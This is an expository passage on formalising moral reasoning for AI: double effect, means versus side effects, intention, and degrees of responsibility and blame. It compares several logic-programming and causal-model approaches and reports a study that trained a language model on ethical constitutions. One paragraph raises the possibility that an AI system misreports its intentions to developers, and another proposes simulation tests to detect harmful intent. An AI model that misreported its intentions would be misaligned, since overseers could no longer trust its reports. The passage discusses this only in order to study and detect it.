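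| Close gate 3 | 9 saved | 9 saved | 9 |

An agent should obviously close gate 3, even though the agent can be certain that another act would have better actual consequences. Parfit concludes that agents should aim for the greatest expected value and that we should judge blame the same way. By the standard of actual consequences, Hitler's parents acted wrongly by having him, but they deserve no blame because they couldn't have known what he would do.

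James Lenman argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we have almost no idea which acts are right. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman during a raid. She is a distant ancestor of Hitler. If the bandit had killed her, Hitler would never have existed, so sparing her passes the but-for test as a cause of the Holocaust. Killing someone or having a child affects who exists in every later generation, and many smaller acts do too, since a slight delay can change which child a couple conceives. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.

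J. J. C. Smart suggested in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) that the effects of an act usually die away, like ripples on a pond. This is hard to believe of acts that change who is born. A better reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. The woman's descendants might include a tyrant or someone who prevents a tyranny, and the bandit has no evidence that either is more likely. Only the foreseeable effects are left to count, and the bandit can foresee that killing her would be terrible for her.

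Lenman doubts that ignorance entitles us to treat the possibilities as equally likely. Even if it does, he thinks the visible consequences give us only a very weak reason to prefer one act, like the reason we would have to prefer one plan for the D-Day landings because a dog would break its leg under the other. But if we accept expected value as the standard, the reason doesn't seem weak, because the unknown effects, though huge, are no more likely to favour one act than the other.

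Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this reply for cases like the bandit's, where the evidence is symmetrical. She thinks it fails when our evidence about long-term effects conflicts. For example, paying for mosquito nets saves children from malaria but also affects population growth, and there are reasons to expect both good and bad results from that. Such effects don't obviously cancel out, and it may be unclear what probabilities to give them.

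Every program stops predicting consequences at some point. If a model of the two factories ends when the villagers lose their water, later effects don't count in the choice. It is reasonable to leave out effects on who the villagers' great-grandchildren marry, but it would be a mistake to leave out pollution that might stay in the lake for fifty years, because the designer has evidence about how long it might last.

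### Answering for what other people will do

Some effects are easy to foresee but depend on other people's decisions. Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, objected to how utilitarians treat such effects. In his best-known example, Jim arrives in a South American town where Pedro, a soldier, is about to shoot twenty captives. Pedro's captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, Pedro will kill all twenty as planned.

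Comparing whole outcomes makes Jim's choice between one death and twenty easy. Williams says that this approach makes Jim as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, an idea he calls negative responsibility. He argues that if Jim refuses, it is misleading to describe the deaths as something Jim did to the world through Pedro, because that leaves out Pedro's intentions. Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot anyway, but he objects that utilitarianism makes the answer obvious and ignores the difference between Jim killing someone and Pedro doing so.

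A program that adds up consequences can include that difference by ending each action's list of consequences where another person makes a choice, as the distinction between causing and enabling allows. But then shooting has one death on its list and refusing has none, so the program would rank refusing above shooting, even if Pedro were about to kill twenty thousand captives. To match Williams's judgement about Jim, a program would have to count deaths that other people choose to bring about but give them less weight, and somebody would have to decide how much less.

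In Williams's other example, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and the work will go faster. George should accept if he judges by whole outcomes, but Williams thinks it is permissible for him to refuse. Factory A is in a similar position if B is certain to pollute. Its owner would give up 10 by refusing to pollute and would not help the village. A utilitarian has to call that refusal a mistake, but Williams could allow the owner to care about not being one of the people who poisoned the lake.

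## Telling a means from a side effect under double effect

Double effect distinguishes throwing the switch from pushing the onlooker through its means-end condition, which forbids achieving a good effect by means of a bad one. The but-for test gives the same result for the agent's act in both cases, so we have to apply it to the bad effect instead.

### The counterfactual test for means

Suppose an act A led to a bad effect E and a good effect G. Then:

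E was a means to G if, had the agent done A without E occurring, G would not have occurred.

If G would have come about anyway, E was a side effect. In a causal model, we leave the act alone, set E to 0 and see whether G changes:

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The agent throws the switch: A = 1 | The agent pushes the onlooker: A = 1 |
| Bad effect | The train hits the person on the side track: E = A | The train hits the onlooker: E = A |
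| Good effect | The five live: G = A | The five live: G = E |
| If we set E to 0 | G stays at 1 | G changes to 0 |
| Result | Side effect | Means |

Without the ban on backtracking, every side effect of an act would look like a means. We could reason that if the train had not hit the person on the side track, the agent must have left the switch alone, so the five would have died.

Pereira and Saptawijaya use this test in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*. Their program finds an explanation of what happened, overrides the rule that produced the bad effect, and then checks whether the goal still follows. They try it on two bombers who kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber attacks civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, so the rules link the bombing to the deaths, the deaths to terror, and terror to the end of the war. Without the deaths, the war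 would have continued, so the deaths were a means. The tactical bomber destroys a military target, which ends the war, and also kills civilians nearby. The war would have ended without these deaths, so they were a side effect.

Unlike in their earlier program, the programmer writes down only what leads to what, and doesn't label any killing as intentional.

### Other ways of programming the condition

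*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) applies the but-for test to Kant's related rule that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Under the paper's main definition, an agent treats someone as a means if the act, or one of its consequences, affects that person and is a but-for cause of one of the agent's goals. The agent treats someone as an end if at least one of the agent's goals benefits that person and none harms them. An act is permissible if everyone the agent treats as a means is also treated as an end.

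The agent may throw the switch, because the five would survive even if the train spared the person on the side track. Lindner and Bentzen also offer a stricter reading, on which the agent treats everyone affected by the act's but-for consequences as a means. That reading forbids throwing the switch, because the person on the side track gains nothing from it.

Their principle is better than double effect at handling harms that benefit the person who suffers them. If Bob amputates his leg to survive, he uses himself as a means, but he is also an end because his survival benefits him. Read literally, double effect's means-end condition would forbid many amputations, because losing the leg is how the patient survives. A programmer who wants to use double effect in medicine needs an exception for such harms.

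Berreby and colleagues use their event-calculus rules for causing and preventing. Their program forbids an act in any of these cases:

1. The act causes a bad event, which causes a good one.
2. The act causes a bad event, which prevents another bad one.
3. The act prevents a good event, which prevents a bad one.
4. The act prevents a good event, which causes another good one.

Pushing the onlooker breaks the second rule, because the train's collision with him prevents its collision with the five. Throwing the switch prevents the collision with the five directly, and the collision on the side track prevents nothing.

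Berreby and colleagues presumably want the last two rules to cover acts such as cancelling one patient's operation so that the surgeon can save five others. As written, these rules can never apply. Each requires a good event that the agent prevented to have caused or prevented something else, but in the program only events that occurred can cause or prevent anything. Under the counterfactual test, however, stopping the operation counts as a means, because if it had gone ahead despite the cancellation, the surgeon would have been busy and the five would have died.

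*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a more drastic test. To find out whether a bad effect was a means, its program deletes every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in that effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. In the switching case, the train is diverted away from two people on the main track, and it still misses them if the person on the side track is deleted. In the pushing case, deleting the onlooker leaves nothing to stop the train, so the two die. The program took 0.49 seconds to confirm that switching meets the condition that the harm not be a means, and 0.055 seconds to find that pushing does not.

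Deleting this much can remove the good effect too. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes less intuitive when the same object is involved in both effects, such as when a bat hits a window and the window breaks. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where the same patient often suffers the harm and receives the benefit. If a drug makes a patient sick for a day and then cures her, deleting the patient deletes the cure, so the definition wrongly counts her sickness as a means to it. Setting only the sickness to 0 leaves the cure in place, so the sickness correctly counts as a side effect.

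### Pushing two people

The test for means fails when there is a backup cause, just as the ordinary but-for test does. In a constructed case, an agent pushes two people off the bridge, either of whom would stop the train. The train hits the first, kills him and stops before it reaches the second.

| Variable | Equation | What happened | First person not hit | First not hit, second held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
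| A: the agent pushes both | Set by hand | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H1: the train hits the first | H1 = A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H2: the train hits the second | H2 = A and not H1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G: the five live | G = H1 or H2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the train had not hit the first person, it would have hit the second, and the five would have lived anyway. The test therefore classifies the first collision as a side effect. Only one person died and five survived, so the act is also proportionate. It is then apparently permissible to push two people but not one, which is absurd, since endangering a second person can't make it permissible to kill the first.

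The equations have the same pattern as those for Suzy's and Billy's rocks, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition handles them the same way. The train did not in fact hit the second person. If we hold that fixed and suppose that it had not hit the first either, the five die, so hitting the first person was a means after all.

Pereira and Saptawijaya come close to this solution in another example, in which two allied countries bomb civilians together and the deaths caused by either would be enough to terrorise the enemy. They ask what would have happened if *neither* had killed civilians, and find that the war would have continued. They justify asking about both by treating the bombing as a joint action by a single agent. That reasoning applies even better to one person who pushes two others. But their procedure requires every part of the supposition to be false, and it is true that the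 train did not hit the second person, so they would have to drop this requirement.

Lindner and Bentzen say that their definition doesn't handle preemption. The five would have died without the shove, so Lindner and Bentzen can still forbid pushing two people if the model states that the shove itself affects each of them. Adding that statement doesn't help if the two are already standing on a side track that leads back to the five, and the agent only throws a switch.

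Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test also fails, because deleting the first person leaves the second on the track. The rules of Berreby and colleagues give the right answer because the second person doesn't count in determining what the first collision prevented, just as the signalman who would have saved the workmen anyway didn't count.

Ignoring backups isn't always right, however. In another constructed case, the side track leads back to the five, but a buffer blocks it, and a man is standing just in front of the buffer. The agent diverts the train, which hits the man and stops. If it had not hit him, it would have hit the buffer and stopped. The equations are the same as before, with the buffer in place of the second person. If we hold fixed that the train did not hit the buffer, the five die unless the train hits the man, so under the Halpern–Pearl definition, hitting him was a cause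 of their survival.

Perhaps it was, since his body is what stopped the train. But the agent had no need of him, and diverting the train seems no worse here than in the ordinary switch case. What matters for double effect is whether the plan needed a victim. We can test this by holding fixed only the absence of harm to other people:

The harm was a means if, had the agent done the same act without harming anyone, the good effect would not have occurred.

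If the train had hit neither of the two people on the track, the five would have died, but if it had only missed the man in front of the buffer, they would have lived. This version requires the program to identify which events are harms, but the doctrine of double effect requires that anyway.

All the tests treat the death in the ordinary switch case as a side effect, apart from Lindner and Bentzen's stricter reading. They compare as follows on the other cases:

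| Test | Push one | Push two | Man in front of a buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and Saptawijaya | Means | Side effect | Side effect |
| Lindner and Bentzen, main definition | Means | Depends on whether the shove counts as affecting people | Side effect |
| Berreby and colleagues | Means | Means | Means |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Means | Side effect | Side effect |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Means | Means | Means |
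| Suppose nobody is harmed | Means | Means | Side effect |

### The loop and triple effect

In Thomson's loop case, the side track leads back to the five people on the main track, and only the body of the man standing on the side track will stop the train. If the train had not hit him, it would have come round and killed the five, so hitting him is a means and double effect forbids diverting the train. Thomson thought diverting it was permissible because she could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

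Public opinion doesn't settle the matter. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite a psychological study in which 56% of respondents thought it permissible to divert the train in the loop case. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) report that people typically judge doing so less permissible than diverting the train when there is no loop.

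The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the *doctrine of triple effect* to permit diverting the train in the loop case. She distinguishes doing something in order that an effect will occur from doing it because the effect will occur. In her example, a host wants to throw a party but doesn't want to clean up alone. The host goes ahead because she expects her guests to feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Similarly, the agent in the loop case diverts the train to get it away from the five, and is willing to do so because it will hit the man and not come round again.

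Pereira and Saptawijaya try to capture this with a second counterfactual: if the agent had not pushed the man onto the side track, the train would not have hit him. In the loop case nobody pushed him, so this counterfactual is false and they classify the act as permissible under triple effect. In a variant, the side track starts empty and the agent pushes a man onto it as well as diverting the train. Here the counterfactual is true, and triple effect forbids the act.

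These are the verdicts Kamm wants, but the second counterfactual tests whether the agent put the man in danger, while her distinction depends on why the agent diverted the train. Someone who throws the switch because he hates the man on the loop would still pass the test.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take triple effect to allow harm as a means if the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. Their program derives an agent's intentions from what the agent believes it ought to do, which in their two scenarios is to save the people on the main track. So it finds no intention to harm anyone, even in the push case, and only the means-end condition rules out pushing. If we drop that condition to permit diverting the train in the loop case, the program will also permit the push.

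### The closeness problem

So far, we have treated the train's collision with the onlooker as the bad effect in the push case. If we treat his death as the bad effect instead, pushing him passes the test. The collision both kills him and stops the train, so the train would still have stopped if he had survived the collision.

Foot noticed this difficulty in 1967. In her example, a fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave and traps a party of explorers behind him as the water rises. The explorers have dynamite, and they might say that they intend only to blow him out of the way, not to kill him. Foot thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse because his death is too close to what the explorers are aiming at, but that they would have trouble saying how close an effect must be to count as intended.

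Jonathan Bennett sharpened the problem with the case of the terror bomber. The bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. If they then got up unharmed, his plan would have worked just as well, so he can say that their actual deaths are a side effect.

The counterfactual test lets a terror bomber excuse the killing as a side effect if we describe the case finely enough. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's model, the deaths directly cause terror. Suppose we add a variable for whether the civilians lie motionless until the surrender, and make it a cause of both the terror and their permanent death. If we then set permanent death to 0, the terror remains and the war still ends, so adding the variable has changed the killing from a means to a side effect.

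Berreby and colleagues avoid the problem in the push case because their program represents the collision as one event, which both stops the train and kills the onlooker. That event is bad and prevents the deaths of the five, so it counts as a bad means. If a programmer split the collision into an impact and a fatal injury, the program would give the opposite verdict, unless the impact was also bad in itself.

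One reply is that an agent intends whatever inevitably comes with the thing they need. This would rule out the bomber's excuse. But the death on the side track is just as inevitable in the ordinary switch case, so it would also count as intended, when we want to call it a side effect.

A more plausible view is that the agent intends a harm that comes before any death. Being hit by a train or blown up harms even someone who survives, and the agent does need that to happen. This view handles the onlooker, the explorer and probably the bomber. It doesn't help if what the agent needs is harmless in itself. Suppose someone can stop the train by making a man stand on a sensor, where a falling rock will kill him. The agent seems to be using him, even though standing on a sensor is harmless.

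Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent intends to involve the victim in something that will further the agent's goal, knowing that this involvement will harm the victim. The terror bomber does, because he needs the civilians to be there, whether they die or only seem to. So does the person who uses the man on the sensor. The agent in the ordinary switch case does not, because an empty side track would serve just as well.

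Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test comes close to Quinn's proposal. Without any civilians, there is nobody to seem dead, so their deaths count as a means. This is the best reason for deleting the people rather than only what happened to them. But the test should then exclude people who receive the benefit, so that a drug's side effects don't count as means to the cure. It also needs to delete all the victims together, or it will allow the agent to push two people.

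Quinn's proposal still forbids diverting the train in the loop case. Someone who agrees with Thomson about the loop has to accept Kamm's distinction or give up double effect.

### Defining intention

Causal tests can show that a plan depended on a harm, but not that the agent wanted the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention using the agent's preferences. They propose that an agent intends an outcome if the agent would have had no reason to act had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

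They assume that the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Let u(a) be the expected utility of act a. Let u(b, O) be the expected utility of an alternative b if the outcomes in a set O nevertheless turned out as they would under a. By doing a, the agent intends to affect an outcome if it belongs to a set O such that:

1. u(a) ≤ u(b, O) for some alternative b in a chosen reference set;
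2. no smaller part of O meets the first condition.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. If planting the bomb gives him a 10% chance of going to jail, planting it is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 100, so Louis wouldn't plant it. He therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 0 and Louis would still plant it, so he doesn't intend her death.

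Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to Louis and planting the bomb is still worth 80. If only one of the victims were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 50, so he would still plant it. Testing the deaths one at a time would therefore imply that he intends neither. If both victims were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 100, so he wouldn't plant it. The definition considers the two deaths together, so it implies that Louis intends both. This is the same solution as supposing that the train hit neither of the people on the track.

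Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intending to affect an outcome from intending the result that occurs. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the death if the patient dies during the operation.

We can apply their definition of intention to the trolley cases by giving each death a utility of −1. Pushing the onlooker is worth −1 and standing still is worth −5. If the train were going to hit the onlooker anyway, it would stop, and standing still would also be worth −1. Pushing would then be no better than standing still, so the agent intends the train to hit him. But if he were going to die anyway without stopping the train, standing still would be worth −6. Pushing would still be better, so the agent doesn't intend his death. The definition therefore has the same closeness problem as the causal test.

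The result for the loop depends on how we write one equation. Pereira and Saptawijaya's rule is that the five survive if the train hits the man. With this rule, the agent intends the train to hit him, as in the push case. Another modeller might say that the five survive only if the train both leaves the main track and hits the man. Then, even if something were guaranteed to hit the man, the agent would still have to throw the switch to keep the train from hitting the five. The agent would therefore intend to divert the train but not to hit the man, which is the result Kamm wants.

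What the agent counts as intending also depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, save only George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to the value of an option for the agent, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and the time and trouble of saving anyone subtracts 1. The agent saves George, which is worth 9, because saving the other two is worth only 8.5. If we compare this only with doing nothing, the agent intends to save George but not to protect the shoes. If we compare it with saving Tom and Jim, the agent intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including whatever society regards as the moral choice in the reference set. That gives the expected answer, but the program needs a moral judgement before it can determine what the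 agent intended.

### Finding out what a machine intends

The same act can come from different intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. They conclude that only the car without this liking complies with double effect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can distinguish the two cars. Suppose a person's death is worth −100 to each car, and a dog's death is worth −1 to the ordinary car and +1 to the other car. If the person were guaranteed to survive, the ordinary car would prefer to steer away from the dog, so it intends only to spare the person. The other car would still prefer to hit the dog, so it also intends the dog's death.

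Govindarajulu and Bringsjord doubt that we can always derive intentions from utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people have little chance of winning it and so don't intend to. This isn't a strong objection to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose definition covers only outcomes the agent acts to affect and takes their probability into account. A more practical difficulty is that a developer may not know the system's utilities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a developer must at least have access to a system's intentions and to what it treats as forbidden. They think compliance can't be verified for a complete black box, because a developer who asks about its intentions has to trust it to report them honestly.

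Behaviour gives some evidence, though. The philosopher Michael Bratman points out that a terror bomber will avoid doing anything else that would cause the civilians to leave before the attack, because he needs them there, while a tactical bomber has no such reason. Developers could test an AI agent in a simulation by giving the intended victim a chance to escape. If the agent acts to prevent the escape, it probably intends the harm. The test also helps apply Kamm's distinction, since an agent that diverts the train only because the man is there needn't do anything to keep him there.

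Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, add and formalise a condition that the agent would rather not have to do the harmful act. The agent must want to be in a situation where some permitted act has no bad effects, and must believe that in such a situation it would not do the harmful act. The car that likes killing dogs would fail this condition, because it would also go after a dog on an open road.

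They need a new account of counterfactuals to tell a means from a side effect. Under their rule, "if p, then q" follows from a set of statements if some part of the set is consistent with p and, together with p, implies q. This would be a poor test for means. Suppose the set includes the statement that the five survived. That statement is consistent with the train missing the onlooker, so we can keep it and conclude that the five would have survived anyway. But we could instead keep the laws of motion and conclude that they would have died. Causal models avoid this problem by recalculating everything downstream of the change.

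T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that an agent's intentions generally don't determine whether an act is permissible, though they affect how we should judge the agent. On this view, it is permissible for either car to hit the dog, but the manufacturer should recall the car that enjoys doing so. This seems the more useful approach for machines. A supervisor that checks acts can use the causal test for means, while developers look for harmful intentions when deciding whether to trust the system.

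### Teaching double effect to a language model

Developers can also state the doctrine in words and train a language model on it. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four "constitutions", each a list of ten principles. One is deontological, meaning it bases the morality of acts on duties and rules. Its fifth article is the doctrine of double effect, under which intending harm as a means or an end is impermissible, but foreseeing it as a side effect may be permissible. Its seventh forbids using anyone merely as a means to help others.

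The researchers started with Mistral-7B, a small language model, and trained it to be helpful but not to be safe. A larger model then criticised and rewrote its answers to harmful requests using each constitution. The researchers trained the small model on 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. For some versions, the rewritten answers covered many kinds of harmful request, and for others only requests about harassment or illegal acts.

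The deontological version trained on many kinds of request gave harmful answers to 6.3% of 240 test requests, down from 92.1% before this training. The researchers also asked each version whether it would endorse various ethical statements, with 100 on deontology and 100 on utilitarianism. These are the percentages of answers that agreed with each theory:

| Version | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
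|---|---|---|
| Before training on a constitution | 63 | 61 |
| Deontological, many kinds of request | 63 | 16 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96 | 35 |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 94 | 60 |
| Consequentialist, many kinds of request | 13 | 82 |

The constitutions clearly affected which theory the models endorsed, even though the training examples were only answers to ordinary requests. But a model can agree that duties matter regardless of consequences without being able to tell the switch case from the push case. The training may not have taught this distinction. In the example Del Pinal and colleagues print, a user asks how to ruin a coworker's reputation, and all four constitutions lead to a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse such requests without applying the article on double effect.

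To test whether a model has learned to tell a means from a side effect, researchers would need pairs of cases with the same act and the same death, where the death is a means in only one case. They could ask about a man standing on a looped track, with a buffer behind him in one version and none in the other.

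## Dividing responsibility among several agents

A definition of causation determines only whether an agent was a cause, so it treats one of the six voters who narrowly elected a candidate the same as one of a thousand who elected him by a landslide. Dividing blame or compensation also requires knowing how responsible each agent was. That depends partly on what the others did, and partly on what the agent knew and could have done instead.

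### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an outcome came to depending on an agent's act:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change to make the outcome depend on the act. If the act is not a cause, the degree of responsibility is 0.

A voter's degree of responsibility for an election result is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's switch would change the result. Suppose Mr B wins by 6 votes to 5. If any one of his six supporters had switched, he would have lost, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If he wins 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

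Chockler and Halpern use the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets us imagine that other people had voted differently. The modified version gives the same degrees of responsibility for these votes, but it derives them from the size of the group that causes the result. Any six voters together are a complete cause of an 11–0 win, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

These degrees are not shares of anything, and they need not add up to one. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, does produce shares. It adds the agents one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference that each makes on joining. For the winning voters, the two measures compare as follows:

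| Result | Degree of each | Total of the degrees | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| 100–99 | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |

The degree of responsibility is the same for the only voter in a 1–0 election as for each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election, though the hundred might reasonably feel less responsible. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and mention that Halpern was working on an alternative based on the Shapley value. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds that the degree doesn't behave like a probability.

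Shapley shares can assign responsibility to someone who didn't cause the outcome. If we calculate them only from who threw a rock, Billy gets half the responsibility for the broken bottle, although his rock never touched it. We therefore have to work out who caused the outcome before we divide responsibility for it.

Chockler and Halpern also consider two people who dump garbage on a porch, one 900 pounds and the other 100. The porch can hold 999 pounds, so it collapses. They write that each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and propose weighting the acts so that the 900 pounds counts for more. But the porch would have held either load alone, so by their definition each person has a degree of 1, and the weights make no difference. The weights do help when either load alone would be enough to collapse the porch. If it can hold only 50 pounds, for example, the weighted degrees are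 0.9 and 0.1.

The degree of responsibility also depends on which situations we count as possible. If we can hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1. If we rule that situation out, we have to suppose that Billy didn't throw, and her degree falls to 1/2.

Courts often do not use fractional degrees of responsibility. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same time, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But Chockler and Halpern point out that, under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy cannot pay.

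### Blame and what the agent believed

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the relevant facts. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame for an agent who did not know them when it acted:

degree of blame = Σ P(s) × degree of responsibility in s

The sum runs over every situation s that the agent considered possible, and P(s) is the probability the agent gave it.

In Chockler and Halpern's main example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows who has which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with live bullets had been certain that he had blanks, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame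 would be 0.

Suppose Suzy considers four situations equally likely: the bottle is already broken, her rock and Billy's will hit it together, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1. Her degree of blame for throwing is their average, 5/8.

We can judge an agent's blame by the beliefs it had, the beliefs it should have had, or the beliefs it had after seeing the result. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects bears no blame for a death by the first standard, but may bear a lot by the second if the side effects are well documented. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have used all three standards.

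The amount somebody pays can depend on whether blame is assessed before or after the outcome is known. Suppose Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300. Before anyone knows whether Glenn will fall ill, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once he has a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

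### Blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure something simpler, which is how much an act raised the probability of the outcome. For an act a and an alternative b:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if b))

blameworthiness relative to b = δ × (N − extra cost of b)/N

The extra cost is what the agent would have given up by choosing b instead of a, or zero if b had the lower cost. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs reduce blame. An act's overall blameworthiness is its highest score against any alternative.

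Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we would not normally blame Bob. If Bob's own death counts as a loss of 90, his blameworthiness is 0.1 when N is 100 and 0.91 when N is 1,000, so the verdict depends largely on the choice of N.

Blameworthiness concerns one outcome at a time. In another example, six people will die if the agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 0.2 probability of dying. If pulling it has no drawback for him, leaving it alone makes him blameworthy to degree 0.8 for the sixth death and not at all for the other five.

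As with blame, we can use the probabilities that the agent should have believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would still blame a drunk driver who was confident of getting home safely.

This measure resembles the but-for test but uses probabilities instead of certainties, and it has the same problem with backup causes. If each factory owner is certain that the other will pollute the lake, both have zero blameworthiness for the villagers' loss of water.

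Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a larger version in which fishermen all overfish until the stocks collapse. Each may justifiably believe that the others will overfish whatever he does, so his blameworthiness can be much lower than the 1/n we might expect for one of n equal participants. If we treat the fishermen as a single agent, however, that agent could have saved the fish, and its blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using Chockler and Halpern's degrees to divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the details to further research.

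### Causing, knowing and being able to avoid

Philosophers usually want more than one of these numbers before they hold someone morally responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees defend a definition of moral responsibility and apply it to "the problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In the 2009 draft, they also resist the claim that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is.

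Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, puts their definition, his own and one based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work into a common form. An agent is responsible for an outcome if:

1. *Control.* The agent had control over its act.
2. *Causation.* The act caused the outcome.
3. *Belief.* The agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else.

Beckers assumes that an AI system controls any action that results from its program running correctly. This avoids the debate about free will, but it makes the control condition very easy to meet. He can accept this because he treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on whether the outcome was bad and what drawbacks the alternatives would have had.

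The three definitions fill in the other conditions differently:

| Definition | The act must be | The agent must have failed to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | A direct cause under the NESS test | The chance of causing the outcome |
| Based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | A cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition | The chance of the outcome |
| Beckers | A cause under his "counterfactual NESS" test | The chance of the outcome or, where that is equal, the chance of causing it |

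Suppose two assassins shoot at the same victim. The first bullet kills the victim, who collapses before the second arrives.

| Definition | First assassin, unsure whether the second will shoot | First assassin, certain the second will shoot | Second assassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
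| Beckers | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |

Braham and van Hees use game theory, where the agents' strategies directly determine the outcome. Their framework cannot represent the order in which the bullets arrived. It therefore treats the assassins as if they had hit the victim together, even though the second assassin's act, however terrible, did not cause the death.

The definition based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner excuses the first assassin if he was certain the victim would die anyway. Beckers finds this unacceptable, because a whole firing squad could escape responsibility by trusting one another to shoot. Under his own definition, the first assassin is responsible because he could have avoided causing the death without making it any more likely.

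Beckers ranks the chance of the outcome above the chance of causing it because of another example. A bomb has three detonators. The first works if only switch 1 is on, the second if only switch 2 is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1. The assassin turns on switch 2, which makes an explosion certain. The colleague leaves switch 1 off, and the second detonator sets off the bomb.

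The assassin seems clearly responsible, yet he chose the act less likely to be a cause. Turning on switch 2 would cause the explosion only if his colleague left switch 1 off, which had a 40% chance. Leaving switch 2 off would have been a cause if his colleague turned on switch 1, which had a 60% chance, because the first detonator would then have worked alongside the third. He is therefore not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition, even though he made the explosion certain.

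Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It is the increase in the chance of the outcome due to the act, plus α times the increase in the chance that the act causes the outcome, where α is a weight that the user chooses. Suppose two assassins hit their victim at the same time. The first thought there was a 10% chance that the second would shoot, and the second thought there was a 90% chance that the first would. If α is 0.1, the first assassin's degree of responsibility is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and the second's is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Although both did the same thing, the first is more responsible because he thought the other was unlikely to shoot.

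### People who follow orders

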